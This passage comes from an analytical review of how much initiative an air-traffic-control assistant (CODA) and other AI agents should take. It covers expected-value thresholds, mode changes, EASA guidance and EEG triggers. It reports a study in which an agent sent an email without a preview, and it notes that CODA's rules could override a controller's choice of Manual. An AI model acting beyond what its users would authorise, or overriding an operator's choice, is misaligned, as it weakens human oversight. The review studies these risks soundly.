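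Heavy traffic makes the choice harder because it changes several of the values together. Questions bother a busy controller more, so suppose asking is now worth +4 when the controller wants the action and −4 otherwise. In a quiet period with working vetoes, acting was the best option when the probability that the controller wanted the action was above 0.67. If every veto still works in heavy traffic, that threshold falls to 0.5. But if the controller also misses half the vetoes, it rises to 0.73.

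CODA does not estimate *p*. When demand rises, it can switch from asking to acting without any new information about what the controller wants. Under Horvitz's rule, this would be justified if the extra burden of asking outweighed the harm from the extra vetoes that a busy controller misses, but nobody has yet shown that it does. The pilots' poor detection under time pressure is a reason to doubt it, although that finding came from a consent procedure.

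The pilots' results also cast doubt on the value of asking. The score of −2 for an unwanted question assumes that the operator always recognises and rejects the mistake. If the operator wrongly approves half the unwanted proposals, and each of these scores the full −30, the average falls to −16. Asking is then worth 22*p* − 16. This beats doing nothing only when *p* is above 0.73, and acting without a veto overtakes it at 0.78, so the wide range in which asking was best almost disappears. This is not much of an argument for acting more often, because below 0.73 the assistant should now leave the task alone.

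The rule has the same problem with instructions that a controller is deliberately holding back. At the 95% probability of the earlier example, with no veto and the original values for asking, the assistant should act unless the harm from a wrong action exceeds 78 on this scale. A harm that large is plausible only if the designer counts the controller's lost option as part of it.

### How people respond when the system starts

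Expected value also leaves out how people feel about the assistant taking over. Adam and colleagues compared delegation started by the user with delegation started by the technology. According to the summary in *Assistant or Actor* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), people felt more in control and more satisfied when they started the delegation themselves, while delegation by the system could provoke reactance. Reactance is the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose. In practice, a controller who resents the assistant can refuse good offers or keep it in Manual.

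Pochampally and colleagues ran a study with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files, browse the web, run commands and send messages. Twenty computer science undergraduates each used it for five tasks in a session of about 45 minutes. The tasks were to find a tuition deadline in a folder, write and send an email to a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days of work, and check which version of an assignment to submit. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent with such a wide range of actions.

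After each task, the students rated the agent on seven five-point scales, including trust and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The email produced the sharpest drop in trust, to an average of 3.10, and the strongest wish to be asked first, at 4.65. Checking the assignment had higher stakes but did not cause the same reaction, so stakes alone did not explain the drop. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that trust fell because the email was both irreversible and visible to an outsider.

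They also describe "delegation regret", which people feel when the agent acts beyond what they would have authorised, even if it makes no mistake. The students reported this when the agent acted without a preview, even when they rated the result as successful, so a test that counted only errors would have missed it.

The students had asked the agent to draft and send the email, so in one sense *p* was close to 1. But they wanted to see this particular message before it went. A designer who applies Horvitz's rule must therefore estimate whether the user wants the exact action, with its wording and recipient, and not just whether the user wants the task done.

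The study had only five tasks, and the email was the only one in which the agent sent something to another person, so the study cannot separate the effects of irreversibility and visibility. Pochampally and colleagues classed the assignment check as irreversible too, but the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check its answer before submitting. The difference between the two tasks may therefore reflect whether the agent acted or only advised. The student also started the agent in every task, so the study covers only steps that the agent took within a job it already had, which is a milder kind of initiative than taking on a job unasked.

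People may express different preferences when asked in advance. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents in nine areas of life. Each person judged one scenario from each area. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel than physical health, mental health and professional work. In their written answers, many were happy for the agent to do much of a task as long as a person stayed involved, supervised it or had the final say.

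Communication was among the areas that survey respondents were most willing to hand over, but the students trusted the agent least when it sent a real email to a test account. The samples and questions differ too much to compare the results properly. Still, it is easier to accept help with messages in principle than to watch an agent send one you haven't read, and a designer who relied only on surveys might let an agent do too much.

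A preview helps only if people can judge it. Pochampally and colleagues argue for requiring confirmation before irreversible actions, citing Virk and Liu's finding that people without programming experience often missed critical flaws in AI-coded analyses, even after an explicit warning that the AI makes mistakes. That finding seems at least as much a reason to doubt confirmation, since someone who cannot see a flaw will approve the work that contains it. Pochampally and colleagues also cite He and colleagues, who found that users easily misjudge an agent whose plan looks plausible but contains subtle errors.

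So a policy that asks permission may satisfy people without protecting them. Approval is still valuable because people want a say in what happens in their name, and a controller who has that say may be more willing to keep using the assistant. But designers should measure how satisfied people are separately from how well they catch bad proposals.

### Named modes or a sliding scale

The assistant moves in steps between the named contracts described so far. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) proposes a continuous alternative for AI systems in which a main agent hands subtasks to specialised ones. Based on the task and the current situation, the delegation policy selects a sub-agent and sets a delegation degree α between 0 and 1. At 0, the sub-agent only recommends an action, and at 1 it acts without review. In between, the system blends the sub-agent's action with a baseline action,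 which a person might specify.

The method has two levels, hence "bilevel". An outer network assigns each situation *s* a weight λ(*s*) between 0 and 1. An inner process then looks for the delegation policy that minimises

λ(*s*) × safety loss + (1 − λ(*s*)) × efficiency loss

The safety loss is the expected share of unsafe delegation decisions, and the efficiency loss is the penalty for doing the task badly or not at all. The policy must also keep the probability of a safe decision at or above 1 − δ in every situation. Sun's example of δ = 0.05 allows up to 5% of decisions to be unsafe. Greater risk is meant to raise λ and thereby lower α, leaving more authority with the main agent or a person.

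Experts have to define "safe". In Sun's planned medical test, a decision is unsafe if the treatment conflicts with a recorded allergy, or if α exceeds 0.70 for a patient whose illness is above a set severity. The limit on α is 0.80 for an investment portfolio in a volatile market and 0.60 for a student who has just given three wrong answers in a row.

A blend makes sense for investments. If a sub-agent wants to put 10% of a fund into one share, the baseline is 2.5% and α is 0.6, the fund puts in 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2.5%, or 7%. It is much less clear how to blend a coordination call, because either the assistant or the controller makes it. Many delegated tasks are like this.

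Proactive-Strong has no obvious place on Sun's scale either. The assistant takes on the whole task, which suggests α = 1, but a person can still stop it, which α = 1 rules out. One number cannot show both how much the assistant does and what the operator may do about it. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, draws a related distinction between autonomy (how independently the AI works on what it has been given) and initiative (whether it waits for a person or acts on its own). CODA's move from Proactive-Light to Proactive-Strong raises initiative without changing which tasks are eligible, a difference that a single degree of delegation could hide.

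Sun presents a theorem that a higher safety weight never makes the policy less safe. But the proof assumes that a higher weight never increases the safety loss, which is nearly the conclusion. The theorem also applies to each situation, while the assumption covers only the average over all situations, which can improve even when a rare and dangerous situation gets worse.

A bigger worry is that the outer network learns its weights by adjusting λ to minimise the weighted sum of the two losses. A weighted average of two numbers is smallest when all the weight is on the smaller one, and this incentive to go to an extreme remains even if the inner policy adapts to the weight. As the formula stands, training therefore rewards the network for favouring whichever goal is easier to meet. The network may delegate almost nothing if that goal is safety, but if it is efficiency, the network can neglect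 safety in a risky situation up to the limit that δ allows. The fixed caps on α would then provide most of the protection.

The first version of the paper has a plan for experiments but no results. Sun does commit to conditions that would count against the method. For example, if a version with a fixed weight came within 1% of the full system on the main combined measure of safety and efficiency, that would show that the learned weights are unnecessary.

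With a continuous degree, small changes in risk need not cause a jump in behaviour, but an operator cannot do much with the number. A controller who sees "Proactive-Light" knows that the assistant will wait for an answer. If the display instead changes from 0.62 to 0.71, the controller knows that the assistant has more authority, but not whether it will now send a message, how to stop it or what silence means. Named modes are also easier to teach and check, because an instructor can go through three modes one by one, whereas a learned network can give a different number for every combination of circumstances.

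Names help only if each one always means the same thing. If "Proactive-Light" waited for approval of code changes but sent routine reminders to the next sector automatically, the controller would have to remember the exceptions, and the name would be little more useful than a number. A designer can still use continuous estimates behind the display, as long as they lead to one of a few fixed contracts. Sun suggests a similar future extension, in which the system would send a decision to a human reviewer whenever α fell below a threshold. The reviewer would see a request for a decision and would not have to interpret α.

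## Whether the operator or the system should change the mode

An authority contract fixes the terms of each mode, but a policy must also specify who selects the mode. Changing the mode has wider effects than delegating a single task because a mode covers every eligible task. When CODA moves from Proactive-Light to Proactive-Strong, the assistant simultaneously stops asking about code changes, reminders and handovers. To keep a task, a controller who could previously ignore the offer must now cancel the transfer before time runs out.

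The choice is between adaptable automation, where the operator changes the mode, and adaptive automation, where the system does.

### The case for operator control

Supporters of adaptable automation argue that people who set the automation themselves know what state it is in. This is true when they set it, but they know less about what the setting does. For example, pilots who entered a new runway did not notice that the computer had deleted their altitude restrictions. People also forget settings over time, and a controller who takes over the position from a colleague never knew the setting in the first place.

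Supporters also argue that choosing the mode keeps operators aware of their work, since they must look at what is coming to decide whether they need help. This benefit depends on operators reconsidering the choice, because a controller who selects Proactive-Light out of habit at the start of every shift learns nothing about the traffic by doing so.

Another argument for letting the operator change the mode is that people accept an arrangement they chose. The survey of airline pilots and the research by Adam and colleagues both support this, but they measured preferences and satisfaction. A controller may be content with Manual mode and still be too busy to make a coordination call on time.

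In air traffic control, the best argument for letting the operator change the mode may be that the operator has information the system lacks. A controller who holds back four instructions on purpose knows the delay is deliberate, but CODA would classify it as overload and might take more initiative as a result.

### How Playbook lets the operator delegate

Operators of unmanned military vehicles need a way to delegate because one person cannot steer several vehicles by hand. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, proposes giving them the kind of control a manager has over competent staff. The manager remains responsible for the result, can give loose or detailed instructions, and has to know what the subordinate can do. The manager and subordinate also need a common language for tasks. Handing over more authority saves the manager more work.

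Miller's Playbook software takes its name from team sports. A coach calls a play by name, and the players know roughly what to do and work out the details. In Playbook, a shared task model, a hierarchy that breaks each task into smaller ones, replaces the players' training. The operator gives instructions in terms of this model, and a planning program uses the same model to check them and fill in whatever the operator left out.

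One prototype planned missions for unmanned combat aircraft and offered three top-level plays. The "Airfield Denial" play already included an approach, an attack and a return, with an optional attack on air defences. The operator had to add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and could then leave the rest to the planner. The operator could also open the approach phase, choose whether the aircraft flew in formation or dispersed, and keep adding detail down to steps that the aircraft's control software could carry out. A workable plan for several aircraft could take as few as five selections. If the target was beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the planner reported that it could not produce a plan.

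Miller lists five ways to delegate. The operator can state a goal, prescribe a plan, rule out certain actions or states, require certain actions or states, or give a policy that ranks outcomes by value. The mission-planning prototype supported plans and requirements. A separate system used policies to allocate battlefield communications capacity according to a commander's priorities.

Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, adds that a level of automation has several dimensions. An assistant told "Get me to LAX on Monday" has a broader task than one told which website to use and what kind of flight to book. It has more authority if it can book the trip without showing anyone the plan, and more resources if it may spend $5,000 without asking rather than $100. When the operator makes these choices, the automation is adaptable, despite the word "adaptive"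 in the paper's title.

Miller suggests seven degrees of authority:

| Authority | What the automation may do |
|---|---|
| Full | Plan and carry out the task without reporting |
| Inform | Plan and carry out the task, but report what it did |
| Override | Act and report, while the operator can step in |
| Approval | Plan, then wait for the operator's approval before acting |
| Recommend | Suggest a plan and leave the operator to decide who carries it out |
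| Monitor | Follow the operator's own planning and suggest improvements |
| None | Nothing, because the operator has not delegated the task |

CODA's Proactive-Strong, Proactive-Light and Manual roughly match Override, Approval and Monitor, but Miller's approach lets the operator set a different level of authority for each task. On a reconnaissance flight, the automation might need approval to launch an aircraft, have full authority over the route to the target and only recommend how to photograph it. A CODA mode applies the same contract to all eligible tasks, unless the controller keeps a particular flight in Manual. Miller's approach can fit the work more closely but gives the operator many more settings to choose and remember.

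### The case for system control

Making these choices takes effort, and Miller's operator may also be exploring a building or avoiding enemy fire while controlling a vehicle. The mission-planning prototype avoided this problem because people used it on the ground before a mission, when they had time to open menus. Miller's team was still working on a version for use in flight.

Veyrié and colleagues argue that a system that changes the mode itself can spare the controller that task at busy times and help before demand peaks.

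How much work the system saves by changing the mode itself depends on the design. Suppose the assistant takes ten tasks in Proactive-Strong during a rush. The controller spends two seconds reading each notice and five seconds cancelling the one unwanted transfer, for a total of 25 seconds. If the controller also has to select the mode, taking four seconds to enter it and four to leave it, the total rises to 33 seconds. On these invented figures, letting the system change the mode saves only eight seconds, because the controller has to read the notices and cancel unwanted transfers in Proactive-Strong whoever selected it.

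Pressing a button probably takes less effort than noticing that it is time to press it. A controller absorbed in two converging aircraft may not think of the assistant at all, and then a system that tracks demand across the whole sector has an advantage. For a scheme with three modes, like CODA's, this advantage is greater than the button-pressing figures suggest. With Playbook, an operator who wants a detailed plan may face considerable work both in noticing that a change is needed and in specifying it.

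### When there is no time to ask

Some decisions leave too little time for a person to make them. During take-off, pilots stop if an engine fails below a set decision speed. Above that speed they continue, because they may no longer have enough runway to stop. If a warning of engine failure comes just below the decision speed, the aircraft could stop automatically or leave the decision to the pilot.

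A simple model shows what this choice depends on. Let *q* be the probability that the warning is correct. An unnecessary stop costs *A*, and continuing after a real failure costs *C*. The pilot decides in time with probability *r*, and otherwise the take-off continues. A pilot who decides in time makes the right decision with probability *g*. The expected costs are

Automatic stop: (1 − *q*)*A*

Pilot decides: *q*(1 − *rg*)*C* + (1 − *q*)*r*(1 − *g*)*A*

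The pilot's cost has two parts. One comes from real failures after which the take-off continues, because the pilot was late or misjudged the situation. The other comes from false warnings for which the pilot stops. The automatic stop is better when

*q* / (1 − *q*) > (*A* / *C*) × [1 − *r*(1 − *g*)] / (1 − *rg*)

Suppose continuing after a real failure is five times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. The aircraft should stop by itself when the probability that the warning is correct is at least the value in the table.

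| Pilot's accuracy when in time | Always in time | In time half the time | Never in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64% | 26% | 17% |
| 99% | 95% | 28% | 17% |

A very accurate pilot who has enough time to respond should keep the decision unless the warning is almost certainly right. If the pilot responds too late half the time, the pilot's accuracy makes little difference, and the aircraft should act even on a warning that is more likely to be false than true.

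The warning's reliability depends on how often engines fail as well as on the quality of the sensor. If a real failure and a false warning are equally likely in that second of the take-off run, and the sensor detects every real failure, then *q* is 50%. In that case, the aircraft should stop by itself if the pilot would be late half the time, but not if the pilot always has time to decide. The model also assumes that the automatic stop works perfectly, which favours the automation, and that a late pilot never tries to stop, which favours the pilot because a late attempt could take the aircraft off the end of the runway.

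The argument from lack of time applies little to CODA. It mostly supports automatic action on critical tasks such as resolving a conflict, where seconds matter most, and CODA is not allowed to take those tasks. A coordination call that is half a minute late usually does less damage. For routine tasks like this, the case for system control rests mainly on the operator's workload and the need for help to arrive early enough.

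The take-off model also covers a single known action, whereas a change to Proactive-Strong authorises a series of later actions that nobody has examined when the mode changes.

An override doesn't fully solve the operator's lack of time. Miller admits that at the Override level a person may not be able to step in soon enough, and that stepping in might make the system unstable. He leaves the supervisor to manage these risks, perhaps with assistance.

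### Comparing the two fairly

Miller intended his framework partly for experiments on different ways of sharing work between people and automation. An experiment on who should change the mode could easily mislead if the groups spend different amounts of time in each mode. Suppose one group of controllers chooses the mode and uses Proactive-Strong for ten minutes, while the system chooses for a second group and uses it for thirty. If the first group understands the traffic better, the cause could be either choosing the mode or having less automation.

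Pairing the participants would separate these explanations. One controller in each pair would change the mode freely, and the other would handle the same traffic with the same changes imposed at the same moments. If the controller who chose understands the mode and the traffic better, choosing probably helped. A difference in their workload would suggest how much work choosing adds. A third group would work with changes made by the system's own rules, and a fourth would stay in one mode throughout.

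The traffic in the experiment matters as much as the groups. Having the system change the mode would work better during a peak in which controllers forget to switch, while leaving the change to controllers would work better when the right mode depends on a plan that only they know. The experiment needs both situations and should report their results separately, because an average could hide two large and opposite effects.

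Veyrié and colleagues propose comparing CODA with versions that stay in a fixed mode, which would show whether CODA's mode changes help. To show whether controllers or the system should make those changes, the comparison would also need a version in which controllers make them.

### CODA's mixed answer

CODA divides the decision. The system works out the mode, while the controller can select Manual, answer offers, veto transfers and take tasks back.

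In an example from Veyrié and colleagues, several aircraft are about to enter the sector while two coordination actions and a routine message are pending. Without a reliable estimate of the controller's state, the highest mode CODA can use is Proactive-Light, where it marks an eligible task and shows a button to approve the transfer. If a reliable estimate shows that the controller has little spare capacity, CODA may move to Proactive-Strong and start taking eligible tasks. The controller sees the new mode, the change of ownership and a short reason, such as high predicted traffic and task load.

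This only partly answers the objection about effort. Controllers who agree with the change to Proactive-Strong need not do anything, but those who disagree, for example because they are following a plan that the system cannot detect, have to intervene during the rush that caused the change.

CODA also only partly meets the objection about awareness. The display always shows the mode and signals each change, but a controller watching the radar may not see it. The prototype used a separate display as a compromise for research. For operational use, its designers would prefer to put the main cues on or near the radar display, flight strips or task timeline, marked to distinguish the assistant's information from the rest.

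A more basic problem is that the change from Proactive-Light to Proactive-Strong takes away the controller's right to be asked first. Veyrié and colleagues say in one place that the system selects a mode and in another that it computes mode recommendations, but their transition rules have no step at which the controller approves this change. A policy could add one. The system would then ask one question per rush, far fewer than if it asked about every task, and the controller would learn that it was about to start treating silence as approval. But a controller too busy to answer would stay in Proactive-Light, and that may be when Proactive-Strong would help most.

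The controller can lower the assistant's initiative but has no stated power to raise the mode. This is a sensible precaution if the worry is too much automation. But if a colleague in the next sector phones to warn of a rush that is not yet in the forecast, the controller cannot put CODA into Proactive-Strong in advance. The controller would have to assign the tasks by hand, although one action can cover several related tasks. Under operator control, the controller could change the mode as soon as the warning came.

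A controller's choice of Manual may not last. The published rule moves CODA from Manual to Proactive-Light whenever its measure of demand stays above a threshold for long enough, and it doesn't mention whether a controller selected Manual. Read literally, the rule would let the system undo the controller's choice during the same rush. The designers probably did not intend this, since they present the return to Manual as part of the controller's authority. The policy still needs to specify how long the choice lasts and who can end it.

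Miller's idea of delegating by policy suggests another compromise. He notes that supervisors sometimes have to give instructions well in advance, for circumstances they cannot foresee in detail. A controller could likewise decide before a shift, when there is time to choose, whether the assistant may enter Proactive-Strong without asking, and in what traffic. The system would then apply these rules during busy periods, and the controller would know them better for having set them. But personal settings create a problem at handovers, because a colleague taking over the position could inherit an assistant that behaves differently from their own. An organisation could limit this by offering a few standard sets of rules.

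### Where European guidance draws the line

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines three levels of AI in a March 2024 concept paper. At Level 1, the AI supports a person, who decides and acts. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions automatically, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved.

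EASA divides Level 2 into cooperation (Level 2A) and collaboration (Level 2B). In cooperation, the AI helps the user achieve the user's goal, following a predefined division of tasks. In collaboration, the user and the AI work towards a shared goal and readjust the division of tasks in real time, which requires good communication. Only collaboration requires a shared picture of the situation.

The concept paper separates the allocation scheme, which is the full set of tasks the AI could take, from the allocation pattern, which is the set it has at a given moment. For example, a system that manages altitude might control only speed during cruise, but flaps, thrust and attitude as well during the initial climb. These are two patterns within one scheme. The scheme is fixed at both Level 2A and Level 2B, while the pattern is predefined at Level 2A and dynamic at Level 2B.

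A fixed scheme is close to what "bounded" means for automation. CODA's limits come largely from its list of exclusions, and changing mode alters only the pattern of task allocation within them. It is less clear whether that pattern is predefined or dynamic. The designers write the rules beforehand, which suggests Level 2A, but the result depends on live traffic and the controller's responses, which suggests Level 2B. EASA's phrase about readjusting tasks in real time favours Level 2B, but Veyrié and colleagues say only that CODA is not a mature Level 2B system.

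These definitions don't settle who should change the mode. Level 2B requires the division of tasks to be adjustable in real time, but either the operator or the system could make the adjustments. The requirement for an override at any time is harder to meet when the system initiates the change. An automatic stop just below the decision speed would hardly meet it, because the pilot would be allowed to override the stop but wouldn't have time to do so.

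The 2024 guidance also covers only machine learning models whose training has finished before approval, so it would not cover a system that kept learning from each controller during work and changed its behaviour to match.

EASA has not yet turned this guidance into final rules. It published a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, and a second one was due in 2026 to apply the general framework to separate areas of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period for the first proposal had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published the second proposal.

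In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft revision of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, and invited comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3, as well as reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and logic). Designers cannot treat this consultation draft as settled guidance.

For the conference, EASA also drew up questions that authorities could put to applicants, including whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For CODA, the question is whether a controller can notice during a rush that the mode has changed, judge whether the change suits the traffic, and select Manual if it does not.

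## What the system may measure before it takes more initiative

A system that changes its own mode needs evidence that the operator could benefit from more help. A trigger is a measured or predicted condition that permits the change, such as the number of aircraft in the sector or a pattern in the controller's brain activity.

A trigger can raise the assistant's initiative when the controller needs no help (a false alarm) or leave it low when the controller does need help (a miss). A false alarm does little harm in Proactive-Light, where it only puts an unwanted offer on the screen. It does more harm in Proactive-Strong, where the controller has to spot and cancel the unwanted transfers. A miss leaves the controller no worse off than without an assistant, unless they have come to rely on it and expect it to pick up a call.

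### Five kinds of trigger

The simplest triggers are events in the work itself. A policy could permit Proactive-Light whenever more than ten aircraft are in the sector. Controllers can anticipate this change because they can count the aircraft too. But the count is a poor guide to difficulty. Twelve aircraft following one another along a route may be easier to handle than five converging ones, yet the rule would permit Proactive-Light only for the twelve.

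Task load is closer to what the controller has to do. But CODA estimates it from logged events and pending tasks, so the estimate gives a false alarm when the controller is deliberately holding back instructions. It can also miss work done over the radio or telephone. For example, a long negotiation with the next sector about one aircraft may appear in the log as a single coordination event.

A system can also monitor how well the operator is performing. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) describes several cockpit assistants that do this. One of them, the Cognitive Shadow, learns how a pilot decides whether to continue or abandon an unstable approach, and notifies the pilot when a choice differs from its prediction. In a test with three pilots, its models of individual pilots predicted their decisions correctly about 89% of the time. If all the pilots' decisions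 were sound, roughly one in nine would have set off a false alarm. Such a model also can't flag a mistake the pilot makes habitually, because it would predict that mistake.

Another assistant, FETA, compares where a pilot looks with the scanning patterns of sixteen experienced pilots. If the pilot neglects an instrument for too long, a voice prompts them to check it. In a test with five pilots, FETA got them to look at the right instruments, but in the simpler landings it slightly increased their workload and their deviations from the correct speed, so unneeded help can make easy work harder. Help triggered by poor performance can also come late, since a controller who has missed a call already needed help before then.

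Physiological signals might give an earlier warning. Hamann (2026), in *Windows into the mind*, notes that researchers often use heart and skin measurements as signs of stress or high arousal. They use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, to assess mental workload and fatigue.

Veyrié and colleagues point out that mental fatigue can raise the heart rate, but so can many other things, and that studies have found conflicting effects for some mental states. A controller who has just hurried back from a break could set off a false alarm. Some physiological signals also lag behind the state that causes them. If the lag is long enough, the system would miss a busy period and then give a false alarm in the lull that follows.

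Only triggers based on model predictions can bring help before demand rises. CODA forecasts the traffic, then the tasks that traffic will bring, then the effect of those tasks on the controller. *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller's Mental States* (Cañas, López de Frutos and colleagues, 2026) describes the psychological part of this chain. It distinguishes the mental resources a task demands, the resources a person has available and the effort the person applies. If an aircraft arrives ten minutes late, every step of the forecast is wrong, because the tasks and the strain arrive late as well.

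Cañas and colleagues warn that psychological models that fit past data well have often predicted the future poorly. Their simulations with expert controllers only partially validated the model's initial parameters. Predictions are also hard to check once the system acts on them. If CODA forecasts an overload and takes over some tasks, and no overload follows, the help may have prevented it or the forecast may have been a false alarm.

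All five kinds of trigger give evidence about whether the operator needs help, which is different from whether they want it. *PRISM* (2026), a framework for AI agents that offer help unasked, estimates how likely a person is to need help and how likely they are to accept it. It weighs these estimates against the downsides of intervening, and reasons at greater length only when the decision is close. An estimate of acceptance could help CODA when a controller is holding back four instructions, since that controller would probably refuse the offer. But people also accept bad offers, as the pilots who approved faulty clearances did, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show that the offers are good.

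### Why rare conditions produce false alarms

Even a fairly accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if the condition it detects is rare. In one laboratory comparison, *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, EEG distinguished people who were actively performing a task from people who were monitoring automation with 76% accuracy. Suppose a detector of strain in controllers were equally accurate, correctly classifying 76% of strained minutes and 76% of unstrained ones. If a controller were strained for 100 minutes out of 1,000, the detector would give 76 correct alarms and 216 false ones, so only 26% of its alarms would be correct.

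If the system uses the detector only in heavy traffic, and the controller is strained for half of that time, its alarms are right 76% of the time. According to Causse and colleagues, Schwerd and Schulte improved on FETA in a similar way by adding flight data, so that a neglected instrument set off an alert only when it mattered to the flight. This substantially reduced unnecessary alerts, and the system still detected inadequate monitoring.

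Combining signals also has a drawback. A system that checks its strain detector only in heavy traffic can't help a controller who is struggling in light traffic.

### CODA's three indices

CODA summarizes its evidence in three indices. The traffic index covers the number and density of aircraft, how many enter and leave the sector, and how they converge. The task-load index covers routine events and pending tasks. The readiness index covers the controller's mental state, and a higher value means a greater need for support. CODA has no separate index of performance, although its estimate of mental state may draw on how the controller uses the workstation.

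CODA rates each index as Low, Medium or High, which count as 1, 2 and 3. It does this once for the present and once for the near future, and combines the two ratings in a weighted score:

S = wc·Xc + wp·Xp

Here Xc is the current rating, Xp is the predicted rating, and wc and wp are their weights. Neither weight can be negative, and together they must add up to 1. Veyrié and colleagues leave the values open. With weights of 0.6 for the present and 0.4 for the prediction, the possible scores are:

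| Rating now | Low predicted | Medium predicted | High predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Medium | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| High | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The score can take only nine values, although it looks continuous. Raising a threshold from 2.05 to 2.15 changes nothing, because no score lies between 2.0 and 2.2, but raising it from 2.15 to 2.25 excludes every case in which demand is high now and about to become low.

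The ratings are also coarse. If High begins at twelve aircraft, twelve and twenty aircraft get the same rating, but going from eleven to twelve adds 0.6 to the score, or 1.0 if the forecast also crosses that threshold.

The weights limit how far CODA can act in advance. A quiet sector with a rush on the way scores 1.8, below both a sector that stays at Medium (2.0) and one whose rush is about to end (2.2). A rating that is Low now and High in the forecast scores 1 + 2wp, where wp is the forecast's weight, so it exceeds a steady Medium only if wp is above 0.5. A designer who wants early help must therefore either give the forecast more weight than the current rating or set the threshold low enough that steady, moderate traffic also triggers help.

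CODA compares the largest of the three scores with its thresholds, which also involve a minimum time before any change. A heavy task load therefore counts even when traffic is light, but the least reliable index can also change the mode by itself. If each index had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm in a given period, the chance of at least one would be 27%. The traffic and task-load indices are not independent, because an aircraft entering the sector adds to both. This lowers the 27% somewhat, but it also makes agreement between these two indices weaker confirmation than it appears.

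### The confidence gate

If the readiness index is missing, or CODA's confidence in it is below a set minimum, CODA calculates using only traffic and task load. The assistant can then go no higher than Proactive-Light, and an organisation can configure it to stay in Manual instead.

A missing reading is not evidence that the controller is coping or struggling. If the system keeps using the last reading, an estimate from before a rush may be wrong during it. If the system assumes that the controller needs support, a loose sensor would be enough to give the assistant more authority. When the system has too little information to decide, it is safer to ask the controller.

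This caution has a drawback, because movement can disturb EEG recordings and the data may be most likely to fail when the controller is busiest. CODA would then drop out of Proactive-Strong and ask the controller questions instead of making transfers automatically. Without this caution, though, CODA would treat silence as consent without knowing whether the controller was in a fit state to object.

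A weakness of the gate is that it uses one confidence value for both current and predicted readiness, so a clear reading of the controller's present state could let a poor forecast through. With the example weights, a controller whose current readiness is Medium scores 2.0 if the forecast is also Medium and 2.4 if it is High, so a wrong forecast could push the score over a threshold. Separate confidence values for the two ratings would prevent this.

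### What researchers have tested

CODA builds on earlier work that used brain signals to adjust automation for air traffic controllers. Veyrié and colleagues cite Aricò and colleagues (2016), who used an EEG index of mental workload to trigger adaptive automation in a realistic control environment, and Di Flumeri and colleagues (2019), whose work on vigilance aimed to keep controllers of highly automated systems from falling out of the loop. Overload is a reason for the system to take on work, but falling vigilance may be a reason to give some back to the controller.

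Testing such a system is difficult because the signal that triggers the automation may also serve as the measure of its success. NINA's *Final Project Report*, from an earlier SESAR project, compares an EEG workload index in easy and hard runs, with adaptive automation on and off. The runs with the automation off are essential because an unusually high reading tends to return to a more ordinary level, so the index would often fall after the automation switched on even if the automation did nothing. A convincing test also needs measures that do not come from the sensors, such as missed calls.

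CODA's final test ran in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports that four controllers from IFATCA, the controllers' federation, handled realistic simulated traffic while people playing pilots talked to them by radio. The core of the simulator was ESCAPE Light, according to CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025). Traffic built up gradually in one scenario, declined after a period of high demand in another, and had two sudden peaks in a third.

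Because of technical constraints, the prototype in the trial delegated whole flights to an AI, whereas the policy published in 2026 delegates only individual support tasks. A yellow circle marked each delegated flight. In the lower setting, the controller had to approve each proposal. In the higher setting, the system assigned selected flights automatically, and the controller could take them back.

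The measurements of the controllers' current state worked better than the forecasts. Bonelli reports that EEG reliably assessed workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance in real time. Predictions of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate and varied too little. Veyrié and colleagues are more cautious about the measurements and call for more research on whether physiological signals can reliably reveal a person's state.

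Bonelli also reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts during peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes to the controllers still learning the system and having to monitor the aircraft the AI was handling. Bainbridge made a similar point about monitoring, that checking a computer can add to the work it was supposed to remove. The review by Causse and colleagues describes a similar result for HARVIS, a cockpit assistant that improved seven pilots' decisions about abandoning a landing without significantly reducing their overall workload.

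With only four controllers, neither the improvements nor the lack of change in workload is strong evidence. If the assistant made no difference and each controller was equally likely to have a higher or a lower workload with it, all four would still have a lower workload one time in sixteen, or about 6%. Even that result would not be significant at the usual 5% level in a simple test, so a real reduction could have gone undetected. Bonelli's presentation also gives no effect sizes for the improvements.

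Other accounts of the project are more favourable. When CODA announced deliverable D6.3, the report on its validation results, it claimed improvements in workload, stress and fatigue. The announcement covers a concept workshop and a small-scale simulation as well as the final trial, so the improvement in workload may have come from the earlier simulation. Causse and colleagues, who include two members of the CODA team, write that the simulations showed adaptive automation can balance workload effectively. Bonelli's account deserves more weight on workload because it is about the March trial and explains why workload did not fall.

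It is hard to predict how workload would change under the published policy. Handing over a whole flight removes all the work connected with it, while handing over a code change removes very little. But the controller also has much less to monitor when the assistant handles only a code change. The trial doesn't show which effect would be larger.

### A drowsy controller in light traffic

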